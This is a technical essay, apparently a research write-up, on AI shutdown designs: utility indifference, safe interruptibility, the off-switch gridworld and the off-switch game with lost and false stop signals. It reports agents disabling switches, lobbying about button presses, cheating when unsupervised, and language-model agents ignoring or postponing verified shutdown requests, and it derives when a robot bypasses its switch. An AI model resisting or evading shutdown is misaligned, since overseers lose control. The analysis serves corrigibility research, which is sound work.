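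The robot will also lose money by betting on the signal. Suppose someone offers it a bet in which it wins 2 if the signal differs from the person's decision and loses 1 if they match. The robot counts only the cases in which the device sets the signal at random. A match has a probability of one half in those cases, so the robot values the bet at 0.5, provided that both of its goals value money. But the signal matches the decision in 999 cases out of 1,000, so the robot loses 0.997 on average.

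These designs leave the agent's beliefs correct and make only its preferences odd. But Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if it held a false belief, so it loses the same bets as an agent that did hold one. Correct beliefs still have a practical advantage, because an agent whose designers had rigged its beliefs would sometimes find that something impossible had just happened, as Armstrong objected in the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*.

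Armstrong prefers the *translation* approach, which leaves the real probabilities in place and corrects for the agent's influence on them. Suppose U_N would apply with a probability of 0.5, and an action raises this to 0.7. Whatever happens next, the agent subtracts 0.2 from the weight of U_N and adds it to the weight of U_S, so the expected weight of U_N is still 0.5. In the simplest version, a press then leaves the agent with a weight of −0.2 on U_N and 1.2 on U_S, so it stops pursuing its old task and has a slight incentive to undo it. Armstrong acknowledges that this version can produce unusual mixtures of rewards, and a more complicated version keeps the weights between 0 and 1. Both versions need a correct estimate of how much the agent's action changed the probability.

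A proposal published online in 2024 splits the odd beliefs between two subagents. One pursues normal operation and reasons as if something outside the world had set the button to "unpressed", while the other pursues shutdown and reasons as if it had been set to "pressed". If they cannot agree on an action, the agent takes a default action. Because each is sure about the button, they readily agree that whichever turns out to be right will then take control. Until then, each can veto any plan it considers worse than the default. Plain indifference does nothing to discourage the agent from building a successor that cannot be stopped, but in this design the shutdown subagent would normally veto such a plan.

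Critics noticed that this agent, too, would bet that the button's state is independent of the person's actions. A defender replied that some inefficiency is to be expected of a corrigible agent, and suggested adding a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and only places bets. It remained unclear whether this would bring back an incentive to influence the button. Another critic argued that the subagents might be certain of the button's state but not of the signal that reports it to the software, and so might tamper with the signal. The reply was that each subagent expects the button to be in the state it prefers, and a wrong reading could only hurt it.

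That reply holds up when one separates the two kinds of fault. In the world that the normal subagent imagines, nobody has pressed the button, so only a false stop can hurt it. With coffee worth 10 and φ = 0.02, it expects to lose 0.2, so it would give up as much as 0.2 to make the line more reliable, but nothing to reduce λ. The shutdown subagent cares about λ but not φ. Together they have reason to reduce both faults, although they would have to bargain over switching from continue-by-default to stop-by-default, which lowers λ and raises φ. However, this incentive protects the stop channel only from the button onward, and the proposal states that it does not try to keep the button working or protect the people who press it.

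### A correction based on the wrong beliefs

Compensation designs have their own dependence on belief. The correction f in utility indifference works because the agent computes it from the same probabilities that it uses to choose its actions. Suppose the designers instead fix the compensation in advance at some number f′. Write p for the probability that the agent observes a press after its first action, and v_N for the value of U_N over the cases without one. Since f = v_N − E[U_S | Press; a_1], the agent's expected utility is

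(1 − p) × v_N + p × (E[U_S | Press; a_1] + f′) = v_N + p × (f′ − f)

This derivation is not in the papers, but it takes one substitution. If f′ equals f, the probability of a press drops out. The agent has a reason to avoid presses if f′ is too small and to cause them if f′ is too large.

An engineer who misjudges how often the agent believes presses get lost will get f′ wrong. In the two-world example with presses only in the world worth 10, v_N is 4 for λ = 0 and 4.545 for λ = 0.1. Suppose a shutdown is worth 0 and the engineer sets the bonus for a perfect channel, but the agent believes that one press in ten gets lost. The bonus is then 0.545 too small. The agent observes a press with probability 0.45, so its expected utility is 4.545 − 0.45 × 0.545 = 4.3. The agent gains about 0.005 for each percentage point by which an action lowers the probability of a press, provided the action leaves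 v_N unchanged.

| Bonus set for | Agent believes | Presses only in the world worth 10 | Presses only in the world worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | 0.545 too low: avoid presses | 0.545 too high: cause presses |
| λ = 0.1 | λ = 0 | 0.545 too high: cause presses | 0.545 too low: avoid presses |

The true loss rate does not appear in this table. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows how the world works, but warn that if its model is wrong, designers must apply all these methods using the agent's model. If the agent is wrong about λ, an engineer who bases the bonus on the correct value may therefore create an incentive that using the agent's value would have avoided. Designers must also update the bonus whenever the agent's estimate changes, for example when the agent learns that someone has mended the wire.

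A small deliberate error in the correction can be useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its own correction, and suggest stabilising it by subtracting only a share 1 − ε of the expected reward under the new goal. In the formula above, this makes f′ − f equal to ε × E[U_S | Press; a_1], so before a press the agent gives a small weight to what happens after it. The earlier agent would leave out the halting code for heavy machinery to gain 0.1 on a project worth 100, although a shutdown without the code is worth −1,000. With ε = 0.001 and a press probability of 0.2, leaving out the code yields 100 − 0.2 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 99.8. Writing it yields 99.9, so the agent writes it. But if the agent believes that more than half of all presses get lost, its estimate of the probability that a press gets through drops below 0.1, and it leaves out the code.

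The drawback is that the agent again has some preference about whether people press the stop button. Holtman tried a cruder version in the car factory, multiplying the whole correction by 0.9. The agent then built a second assembly line that obeys stop signals rather than one that ignores them, but it also lobbied a little to delay the button press.

### When the agent is certain

The correction f contains an average over the cases in which the agent observes a press. If the agent is certain that no press can arrive, this average is zero divided by zero. This does no harm while the agent is right, because it gives a press no weight in its plans. If a press arrives anyway, the agent's compensation is undefined, and so are its beliefs about everything else, because the usual rule for updating probabilities is undefined after an event of probability zero.

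Holtman ran into the reverse problem. His simulated agent can predict with certainty that the button will be pressed at the next step, which leaves the average over cases without a press undefined. He had the simulator use zero, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. No other constant would have restored the balance. He then stopped conditioning on whether the button was pressed and compared the plain expectations of U_N and U_S after the agent's last action. That worked while the agent had little lobbying power. With more, it lobbied for an earlier press, because the calculation went back a step and counted the last action again. A lobbying step also builds nine petrol cars, worth 18 under the old goal and −18 under the new one, so the agent collected a bonus of 36, which was worth more the sooner it came.

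Holtman's final correction is the agent's expected utility under the old goal minus its expected utility under the new one, both taken at the moment of the button press. It does not depend on how likely the press was, so a press the agent had ruled out no longer causes a division by zero. The correction also removes most of the appeal of bets with a built-in button press. When offered a gamble that would either double its output or produce nothing and press the button, an agent with the earlier correction accepted at a 30% chance of winning, while an agent with the final one accepted only at 50% or better. But the agent has to know the state of its world to compute the final correction, and a real agent that has just seen something it thought impossible may not know it.

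A wrong belief can upset this correction too. The agent subtracts a prediction about an agent whose stored reward function is the new one, but the real agent still stores the combined function. Holtman found that the real agent could profit from building a machine that reads the stored function and sabotages electric car production only if it finds the new one. The machine lowers the prediction without lowering real production, so the compensation comes out too high. The agent then lobbied for an earlier press, as the formula for f′ would suggest. Shielding the agent's computer could make such a machine impossible, but an agent with a faulty grasp of physics might still believe in it, and that belief is enough to upset the correction. Holtman therefore changed the correction so that both predictions concern an agent with the same stored function as the real one.

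None of this gives an agent a reason to keep its shutdown goal intact if it is certain that no shutdown signal will arrive. Holtman's agent protects that goal only as long as it assigns some probability to a press. If it wrongly concludes that the button doesn't work, it can let the shutdown goal decay without losing expected utility, and a press that does get through will switch it to whatever remains of that goal.

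## Learning agents that ignore some presses by design

The indifference designs include the button in the agent's calculations, so a wrong belief about the button can make those calculations wrong. Safe interruptibility tries to leave the button out, so that interruptions during training don't affect what the agent finally learns. If this works, the agent never forms a belief about the button that could be wrong. Orseau and Armstrong achieve this by modelling an interruption as a change in the agent's behaviour, not in its world. However, their proof requires the agent to ignore some of the commands it receives for as long as it is learning.

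### Taking over the controls

The warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. On half its trips outside, the operator carries it in out of the rain and it gets nothing, so a trip is worth 0.5 on average. A robot that learns correctly from this experience stays indoors. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because half of the trips the robot has experienced did fail.

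The operator could delete the interrupted trips from the training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce another bias. Suppose the robot sometimes dawdles outside, so the rain catches it more often. In the remaining data, dawdling would appear to have no downside.

In their solution, the operator takes over the controls and makes the robot drive itself in. The learning algorithm then processes the drive home as if the robot had chosen it. The scheme has three parts. The *initiation function* I takes the history so far and returns the probability that it calls for an interruption. It might respond to a camera that detects a cliff edge, or to a signal from the operator's remote control. The *interruption policy* determines what the agent does during an interruption, such as backing away from the cliff or stopping all motion. The third part, θ_t, is a number between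 0 and 1 that limits the probability that an interruption takes effect at time t. At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ_t × I, and otherwise follows its own policy, called the *base policy*.

A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence of θ_t approaching 1 allows it to become optimal in the long run. "Optimal" here means as good as any policy could be from that point on if nobody ever interrupted the agent again. (In a weaker version, only the average shortfall over time has to vanish.)

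An agent that maximizes its reward, interruptions included, can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample has two states. In the first, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, it is worth less than 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, where the last 0.5 is the value of all later rewards if no further interruptions happen. Always choosing b is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent therefore stays in the first state, where it is never interrupted, and would keep getting 1.8 instead of 2 even if the interruptions stopped for good.

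### Q-learning and Sarsa

Many learning algorithms keep a table of the estimated total reward that will follow each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward it received plus a discounted estimate of the reward still to come. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, take that second estimate from different actions. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate in the new state, even if the agent then takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there.

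Suppose the warehouse robot, once outside, can fetch a box and earn 1 or drive back empty and earn 0, and that the operator makes it drive back when it rains. This example ignores discounting and everything after the first trip. Q-learning values going outside at 1, the reward for the best action there, so the robot goes out. Sarsa averages over what the robot actually did, which earned 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so it values going outside at 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong's modification, Safe-Sarsa, replaces the action taken with one drawn from the robot's own uninterrupted policy when it updates its estimate. As that policy shifts toward fetching boxes, the estimate rises to 1.

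If the operator goes back to switching the robot off and carrying it in, Q-learning loses its advantage. Choosing to fetch a box then earns 0 half the time, so the estimate for fetching is 0.5, and even the best action outside is worth less than sorting. The weather and the lost boxes are the same in both versions, which differ only in whether the algorithm records the zero under "drive back empty" or under "fetch a box".

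The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible builds on an older theorem that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. It doesn't matter why the agent tries them. A step taken under interruption is valid evidence about the action taken, so interruptions can disrupt learning only by keeping the agent from trying other actions.

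### How many presses the agent ignores

θ has to stay below 1 because if an interruption always takes over at the cliff edge, the robot never tries its own actions there, and its estimates for them never improve. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the scheme to several learners, requires θ to prevent constant interruption but also to approach 1 in the limit, because people want the agents to respond to interruptions.

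In their Remark 2, Orseau and Armstrong explain that θ and I describe how likely an interruption is "once the red button has been pressed", or once a signed message has arrived, not how likely a person is to press the button. Both parameters are therefore "part of the agent and not of the environment". Even when every stage of the stop channel has worked (the press, its transmission and its reception), the agent carries on with probability 1 − θ because its designers built it to.

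The limit on θ_t matters only where an interruption would otherwise be certain. The agent follows its own policy with probability 1 − θ_t × I, so if the initiation function I calls for an interruption at the cliff edge nine times in ten, θ_t could be 1 from the start. But the definition has to cover every initiation function, including one that calls for an interruption after every press. If the agent can observe the button, then without the limit it would always be interrupted in states where the button has been pressed, and it can learn what its own actions would do there only when it ignores a press.

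Orseau and Armstrong prove that the agent explores enough if it takes a random action with probability c / log t and θ_t is 1 − c′ / log t, where c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1. They don't work out what share of presses the agent then ignores, but it is 1 − θ_t, or c′ / log t. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent ignores 7.2% of presses at step one million and 4.8% at step one billion. The share falls to 1% only when log t reaches 100, which takes about 10⁴³ steps.

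The scheme also draws interruptions independently at each step, so the agent can lapse at any of them. If an operator wants to hold the agent still for 100 steps starting at step one million, the agent lapses about 7 times on average, and the chance that it never lapses is 0.928^100, or about 0.05%.

| Step | c′ | Presses ignored | Average lapses in a 100-step hold | Chance of no lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
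| One million | 1 | 7.2% | 7.2 | 0.05% |
| One billion | 1 | 4.8% | 4.8 | 0.7% |
| One million | 0.1 | 0.72% | 0.72 | 48% |
| One billion | 0.1 | 0.48% | 0.48 | 62% |

How much a lapse matters depends on what the agent can do in one step. A robot arm that takes ten steps a second would twitch seven times during a ten-second hold. An email agent that can delete one email per step would delete up to seven more emails.

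A smaller c′ makes lapses rarer but slows exploration. In a state where the button is always pressed, the agent tries a particular exploratory action only if it both lapses and explores. With four actions and c = 1, this happens about once in 760 visits at step one million if c′ is 1, and once in 7,600 if c′ is 0.1. Designers could also use a variant, not included in the published scheme, that randomly decides whether to ignore the button once per press instead of once per step. The average number of ignored steps would be the same, but the agent would ignore 7.2% of holds completely and obey the rest throughout.

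Orseau and Armstrong also offer a schedule that sets θ to 1 − c′ / √n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited its current state. This schedule improves much faster in familiar states. With c′ = 1, the agent ignores 1% of presses after 10,000 visits to a state and 0.1% after a million. But it always ignores a press on its first visit, and it still ignores half of presses on its fourth. The schedule is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar situations, when people are quite likely to press the button. With c′ = 0.1, the agent ignores one press in ten on a first visit.

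The agent has to ignore some presses because it never stops learning. If designers let it finish learning before they add interruptions, they can set θ = 1, and Orseau and Armstrong note that the result is safely interruptible. They consider continual learning in a changing environment the real problem. Their most ambitious theorem concerns an idealised agent, too demanding for any computer to run, that learns to act well in every deterministic world a computer could simulate. The original version of this agent explores so rarely that θ would have to be 1 − 1 / log(log t), so it would ignore 38% of presses at step one million. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often, which allows a return to the schedule with a single logarithm, and proved that this version satisfies the weaker form of safe interruptibility. They left open whether θ could grow faster and how to handle scheduled interruptions.

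### When presses also get lost on the way

Orseau and Armstrong's model does not include the possibility that a press is lost before it reaches the agent. If we add this possibility, with probability λ, a press takes effect on a given step with probability (1 − λ) × θ_t. For λ = 0.1 and c′ = 1, this is 83.5% at step one million. More training brings θ_t closer to 1, but the probability cannot rise above 1 − λ, which is 90% here.

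A lossy channel does not harm the learned policy, because the theorem holds for any initiation function and the losses only replace one initiation function with another that interrupts less often. Q-learning converges to the same policy even if the losses aren't random, such as when the radio fails only at the cliff edge. The theorem also covers false stops, which add interruptions. A stop-by-default channel that has gone completely dead signals an interruption at every step. At step one million, this leaves the agent in control of only 7.2% of its steps, but given enough time it would still learn its task.

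Lost presses endanger whatever the stop was meant to protect. For example, a robot's route might cross a forklift lane, where an operator stops it whenever a forklift comes. A robot that took account of the stops when learning might find another route. A safely interruptible robot learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it keeps crossing unless something else makes the lane unattractive. If the operator has to stop it 1,000 times and one press in ten gets lost, it drives out in front of a forklift about 100 times. The number of accidents depends on the loss rate and the number of dangerous visits, and safe interruptibility is designed to keep the stops from changing the number of visits.

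Orseau and Armstrong would reply that they assume a correct reward function, so a collision would reduce the robot's reward and it would learn to avoid the lane. But it would have to learn this from collisions, which happen only when a stop fails. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often, including driving in front of the forklift. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a collision that wrecks the robot, and people install stop buttons largely to prevent accidents of that kind.

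### The off-switch gridworld

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) ran a small test of the theory in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their agent crosses a warehouse drawn as a grid, losing 1 point per step and earning 50 at the goal. The corridor to the goal contains an interruption tile that stops the agent half the time. A stopped agent has to stay put and lose points until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can make a short detour to press a button that disables the interruption. A safely interruptible agent would ignore the button and go through the corridor, even though it might be stopped.

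"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two deep learning agents that were recent at the time. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the policy it is following, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, ignored it, as Orseau and Armstrong had predicted, but only after a small change to its code. When the interruption overrode its action, Rainbow had to learn from the action carried out ("up", into a wall) instead of the one it had proposed ("left").

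The theory therefore depends on a second signal, the report that tells the learning algorithm which action the agent took. If this report fails, the zero is again counted under the wrong action. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 100 trips, 50 dry and 50 rainy, and can't tell in advance which kind each will be. If the log wrongly enters a share m of the rainy trips under "fetch a box", the average for fetching is 50 / (50 + 50m), or 1 / (1 + m). Once more than two thirds of the overrides go unreported, this average falls below the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot stays indoors even though every stop worked. (The calculation is not from either paper.) The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises that when an agent has a shield, a program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, the part of the agent that estimates values should learn from the executed action, not only from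 the proposed one.

A shield can avoid the mismatch by limiting the agent's choice beforehand. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this action masking and distinguishes it from methods that modify an action the agent has already chosen. But if a designer used a mask as a stop button, and Q-learning's updates used the best next action the mask permits, its estimates would again reflect the stops. For the warehouse robot, the best permitted action outside would be worth 1 in dry weather and 0 in the rain, so going out would again be worth 0.5.

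### Learning when someone else picks the action

Leike and colleagues explained their result by the distinction between *off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, and *on-policy* algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction is the wrong one. In their more general model, the action carried out can differ from the agent's choice for any reason, such as an interruption, a constraint or a damaged motor, and the change may depend on the agent's whole policy. The agent sees the state of the world when it decides. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes explicit that the agent does not see whether someone is about to override it.

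In this model, Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions. "Virtual Sarsa" does too, although it is an on-policy algorithm. Like Safe-Sarsa, it draws the next action for its update from the agent's own policy. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action actually carried out and, where it converges, takes account of future modifications. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and keep those that earn the most total reward, so they take account of modifications in any way that increases reward. A method that uses only total reward is therefore not safely interruptible as it stands, which is relevant to Orseau and Armstrong's open question of whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

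Langlois and Everitt ran all four algorithms on the off-switch gridworld and on a smaller version of another of the 2017 tests, in which the agent can drink whisky on its way to a pot of gold. The whisky gives it a few points but makes most of its later actions random. They also built their own test, in which the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Cheating earns one point more than honest work in either task, and the real task earns two points more than the simulated one. If the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort that subtracts 3 points.

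| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Picks the real task, tries to cheat, gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Picks the real task, tries to cheat, gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Picks the simulated task and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Works honestly in simulation and cheats in reality |

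No algorithm handled both the off switch and the whisky correctly, because each either takes account of changes to its actions or doesn't. A designer can get both results by deciding which changes the algorithm treats as overrides. If Q-learning learns from the action the agent proposed before the whisky changed it, it treats the stumbling as a property of the world and learns to avoid the bottle. Logging the proposed action fixes the whisky problem, though it would have spoiled Rainbow's result on the off switch. But someone has to sort the faults in advance. If a worn motor sometimes fails to respond to commands and this is logged as an operator's override, the robot will never learn to spare the motor.

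Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that keep getting caught may be preferable, even though they earn the least, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious. This holds only if the supervisor's interventions take effect. If one abort in ten failed, the Q-learning agent would succeed in one of every ten attempts to cheat, and nothing in its training would make it try less often. Evolution strategies are worse even when every abort would take effect, because the supervisor sees an honest simulation and never sends one.

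### Stops as rewards and as requests

Some roboticists train robots to avoid being stopped, which is the opposite of safe interruptibility. One method, RLIF, treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward and, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), learns from it off-policy. Although the learning is off-policy, the robot does not ignore the stops, because they lower its reward.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show what can go wrong even if every stop works. They gave a simulated lander an emergency stop that triggers when it descends too fast near the ground. A lander trained with RLIF learned to avoid the stop by staying away from the ground instead of landing well. Only the best policy would avoid every stop if the supervisor stopped all actions other than the best one, but many useless policies can avoid them when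 the supervisor steps in only to prevent one particular mistake. The lander did land with their own method, RIFT, which starts with a policy built on some prior knowledge of the task and changes it in response to the stops.

In this design, what the agent learns depends on where presses get lost. If the channel loses the same share of stops everywhere, every expected penalty shrinks by the same factor, and the same policies still minimise stops. If the radio fails only at the cliff edge, the edge looks safe, and the robot learns to go there. This follows from the formula for the expected penalty, though Pronovost and colleagues don't discuss lost stops. A safely interruptible agent learns the same policy in both cases but keeps visiting the places where it gets stopped, whereas an agent that avoids interventions learns to stay away from those places if stops arrive there often enough to teach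 it.

For current language-model agents, a stop request often arrives as a message that the model must decide to obey. Nobody overrides the model's actions, so the theorems about interruption policies do not apply, and no schedule guarantees that the share of ignored requests will shrink. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured that share for seven models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded sessions of programming and command-line work. The models could check a request's signature before responding. They failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Without the signature check and the instructions that went with it, the same model ignored or refused 47.5% of requests there, and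 Fable 5's rate rose from zero to 23%.

Doubts about who sent the request explain some of these failures, but in the developer conversations 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the signature. When the model Kimi K3 was told to stop because its token budget was nearly used up, it decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In other cases the model meant to comply. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses from developer conversations that Biyani and colleagues classified by stated reason, the model agreed to stop, gave no reason for delay, and then selected the command that postpones the shutdown.

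## The off-switch game with lost stops and false stops

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the off-switch game to model an AI's decision whether to obey a shutdown request. A robot can carry out its plan at once (disabling the switch if necessary), switch itself off, or wait for a person's decision. The robot's payoff is U, the plan's value to the person, if the plan goes ahead, and 0 if it doesn't. The person knows U, but the robot can only estimate it.

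### Why an uncertain robot waits

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the game with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

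Let p be the expected gain from good plans and n the expected loss from bad ones, each weighted by its probability. For the hotel, p is 18 and n is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Acting yields p − n and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields p, because a person who judges correctly lets all the good plans through and none of the bad ones. Waiting therefore beats acting by n and beats switching off by p. In these terms, Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is that the robot's advantage from waiting is the smaller of p and n. This advantage is never negative, and it is zero only if the robot is sure the plan isn't good or sure it isn't bad.

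Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a theorem about the value of information, according to which free information never makes a decision worse on average. Rob learns from Alice's answer whether U is positive or negative. A robot that already knows U learns nothing from the answer, so waiting is a best choice only if Alice makes no mistakes (Corollary 1). Waiting carries no penalty in this game, but *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) penalizes the agent for asking. Alice also knows everything that matters, whereas in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) private information can lead an agent to avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational.

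People do make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a person who approves a plan with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)). The number β measures how erratic she is. If β is 1, she misjudges a plan worth 1 or −1 in 27% of cases, but a plan worth 10 or −10 only about once in 22,000 cases. Suppose the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

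Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here c is the probability that she overrides what the robot would have done alone, and s is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with U (Theorem 2). The second term is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random. The first is what it gains because they are not random, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the plan's value.

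The rules still carry out her decision every time, right or wrong, and lightning appears only as a contrast. If chance alone decided whether the plan went ahead, waiting would be worth a weighted average of U and 0, which is never better than the robot's best choice on its own. With a real off switch, some stops come from a person who has judged the plan and others from a loose wire. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a formal test of whether a switch works, but the test begins when the agent receives the reply "off", so it can't detect a reply that got lost.

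The noisy person is no substitute for a noisy channel, because she is less likely to err when more is at stake, whereas a radio link is as likely to drop a message about a catastrophe as one about a trivial matter. For a plan of value U, the expected loss from her mistakes is |U| / (1 + e^(|U|/β)). A short calculation from this published formula shows that the loss never exceeds 0.28β, however large U is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes a similar assumption about someone comparing risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. She chooses at random between two that taste equally good to her and hardly ever errs if one is far better.

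### Adding faults to the game

The following calculation extends the published game by adding a rate λ of lost stops and a rate φ of false stops. Suppose that the person judges every plan correctly, that both rates are the same for large and small stakes, and that the robot can disable the switch at no cost. A good plan then survives the wait with probability 1 − φ, and a bad one slips through with probability λ:

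- Waiting yields (1 − φ)p − λn.
- Acting yields p − n.
- Switching off yields 0.

Waiting beats acting when (1 − λ)n > φp. The left side is the harm the switch prevents, and the right side is the good it destroys. Waiting beats switching off when (1 − φ)p > λn.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) had already derived the same expression for human error. In its Theorem 9, the person wrongly rejects good plans with one probability and wrongly allows bad plans with another, and these take the places of φ and λ. The theorem as printed has the probability of a right decision where the probability of a wrong one belongs, but the last line of the proof has the correct version. The paper represents a person who errs as a rational player who wants the opposite of what is good for her, which Benavoli and colleagues call counterintuitive. The representation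 is natural for a faulty line, because a "yes" can arrive as a "no" without anyone wanting a bad outcome.

Lost stops and false stops affect the robot's choice very differently. If φ is 0, the first condition is (1 − λ)n > 0, which holds for every λ below 1 as long as the plan could be bad. A switch that loses 99 stops in 100 still prevents some harm and causes no false stops, so the robot has no reason to disable it. The fixed-goal coffee robot also left alone a button that almost never worked, but it did so because the button rarely got in its way, whereas the uncertain robot keeps the switch because a stop occasionally gets through.

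False stops do give the agent a reason to disable the switch. Suppose a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so p is 9 and n is 1. Acting is worth 8, and waiting on a perfect channel is worth 9. If no stops are lost, the agent defers only while φ is below 1/9, or about 11%. Lost stops lower that limit because the switch prevents less harm, which leaves less benefit to offset false stops. With λ at 0.5, the limit falls to 1/18. If both error rates are the same, the agent defers only while they are below n / (p + n), which is 10% here.

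Suppose random stops, such as those caused by lightning, hit a share r of all waits. In those cases the robot loses the plan's expected value μ, and in the rest it keeps its usual advantage from waiting, Δ. If μ is positive, the robot waits as long as r is below Δ / (Δ + μ). In the example Δ is 1 and μ is 8, so the limit is again 1/9. This version also works for a person who makes mistakes, since Theorem 2 gives the right Δ for her.

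Human error and channel faults add up. Suppose the person misjudges 6% of plans and the channel inverts 6% of her answers. The two errors occasionally cancel, but the robot still receives the wrong answer in 11.3% of cases. It would defer to her if either source of error were present alone, but not with both.

The surer the robot is of its plan, the fewer false stops it tolerates. With stakes of 10 and −10, a robot that is 99% sure tolerates about one false stop in 99 approvals, and one that is 99.9% sure tolerates one in 999. A possible disaster makes the robot more tolerant. If the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01, then n is 10 and p is 9.9. The robot would rather switch itself off than act alone, and if no stops get lost, it will wait even on a line that loses half of all approvals. This requires the robot to know about the disaster. A robot that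 has never considered the bad outcome will treat the plan as reliable and tolerate few false stops.

If a plan is more likely to do harm than good, lost stops matter more. If we reverse the odds in the example, p is 1 and n is 9, and the robot switches itself off once λ exceeds 1/9. By staying idle, it misses some good it could have done with a better channel, but it doesn't tamper with anything.

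### What silence should mean

An engineer who must use an unreliable line can still choose whether silence tells the robot to continue or to stop. Suppose the line loses 20% of all messages, regardless of their content. On a continue-by-default channel, the person sends a message only to stop the robot, so λ is 0.2 and φ is 0. On a stop-by-default channel, she sends a message only to approve, so φ is 0.2 and λ is 0.

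| Channel | Value of waiting | Advantage over acting | The robot's choice | Bad plans carried out, per 100 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9 | 1 | Waits | 0 |
| Continue-by-default, 20% of messages lost | 8.8 | 0.8 | Waits | 2 |
| Stop-by-default, 20% of messages lost | 7.2 | −0.8 | Bypasses the switch | 10 |
| Stop-by-default, each approval sent twice | 8.64 | 0.64 | Waits | 0 |

Safety engineers often prefer stop-by-default channels, which is sound for a machine that can't tamper with its controls. A robot that had to wait on such a channel would lose 18 good plans in every 100 but carry out no bad ones. This robot can tamper, and it bypasses the channel because of the false stops. All ten bad plans then go ahead, compared with two on the channel that looks less safe.

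This happens because a lost message sends the robot back to the default. When the default is to continue, the robot benefits from the person's judgement in 80% of cases and does what it would have done anyway in the other 20%, so waiting can't be worse than acting alone. When the default is to stop, the other 20% of cases yield 0 instead of 8. If the odds are reversed, so that the plan is probably bad, the robot waits when silence means "stop", because it would have stopped on its own anyway, and switches itself off when silence means "go on".

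A designer could therefore keep the robot waiting by treating silence as confirmation of whatever the robot already leans towards. But the switch is supposed to check that leaning, and a robot that is confidently wrong would get "go on" as its default.

Sending each approval twice is a better remedy. If the two losses are independent, both copies are lost only 4% of the time, and the advantage of waiting rises to 1 − 0.04 × 9 = 0.64. But suppose outages that block both copies cause half of the losses. An outage then affects 10% of approvals, and outside outages each copy is lost with probability 1/9. Both copies are lost with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 1/9, which is exactly the probability at which deference ends.

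Making the switch harder to disable can also help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a penalty for disabling it as a possible refinement of their game. If the penalty is k, waiting beats acting when (1 − λ)n + k > φp, so in the stop-by-default case any k above 0.8 keeps the robot waiting. The penalty has to count in the robot's own utility, and a more confident robot needs a larger one.

### A switch the robot distrusts

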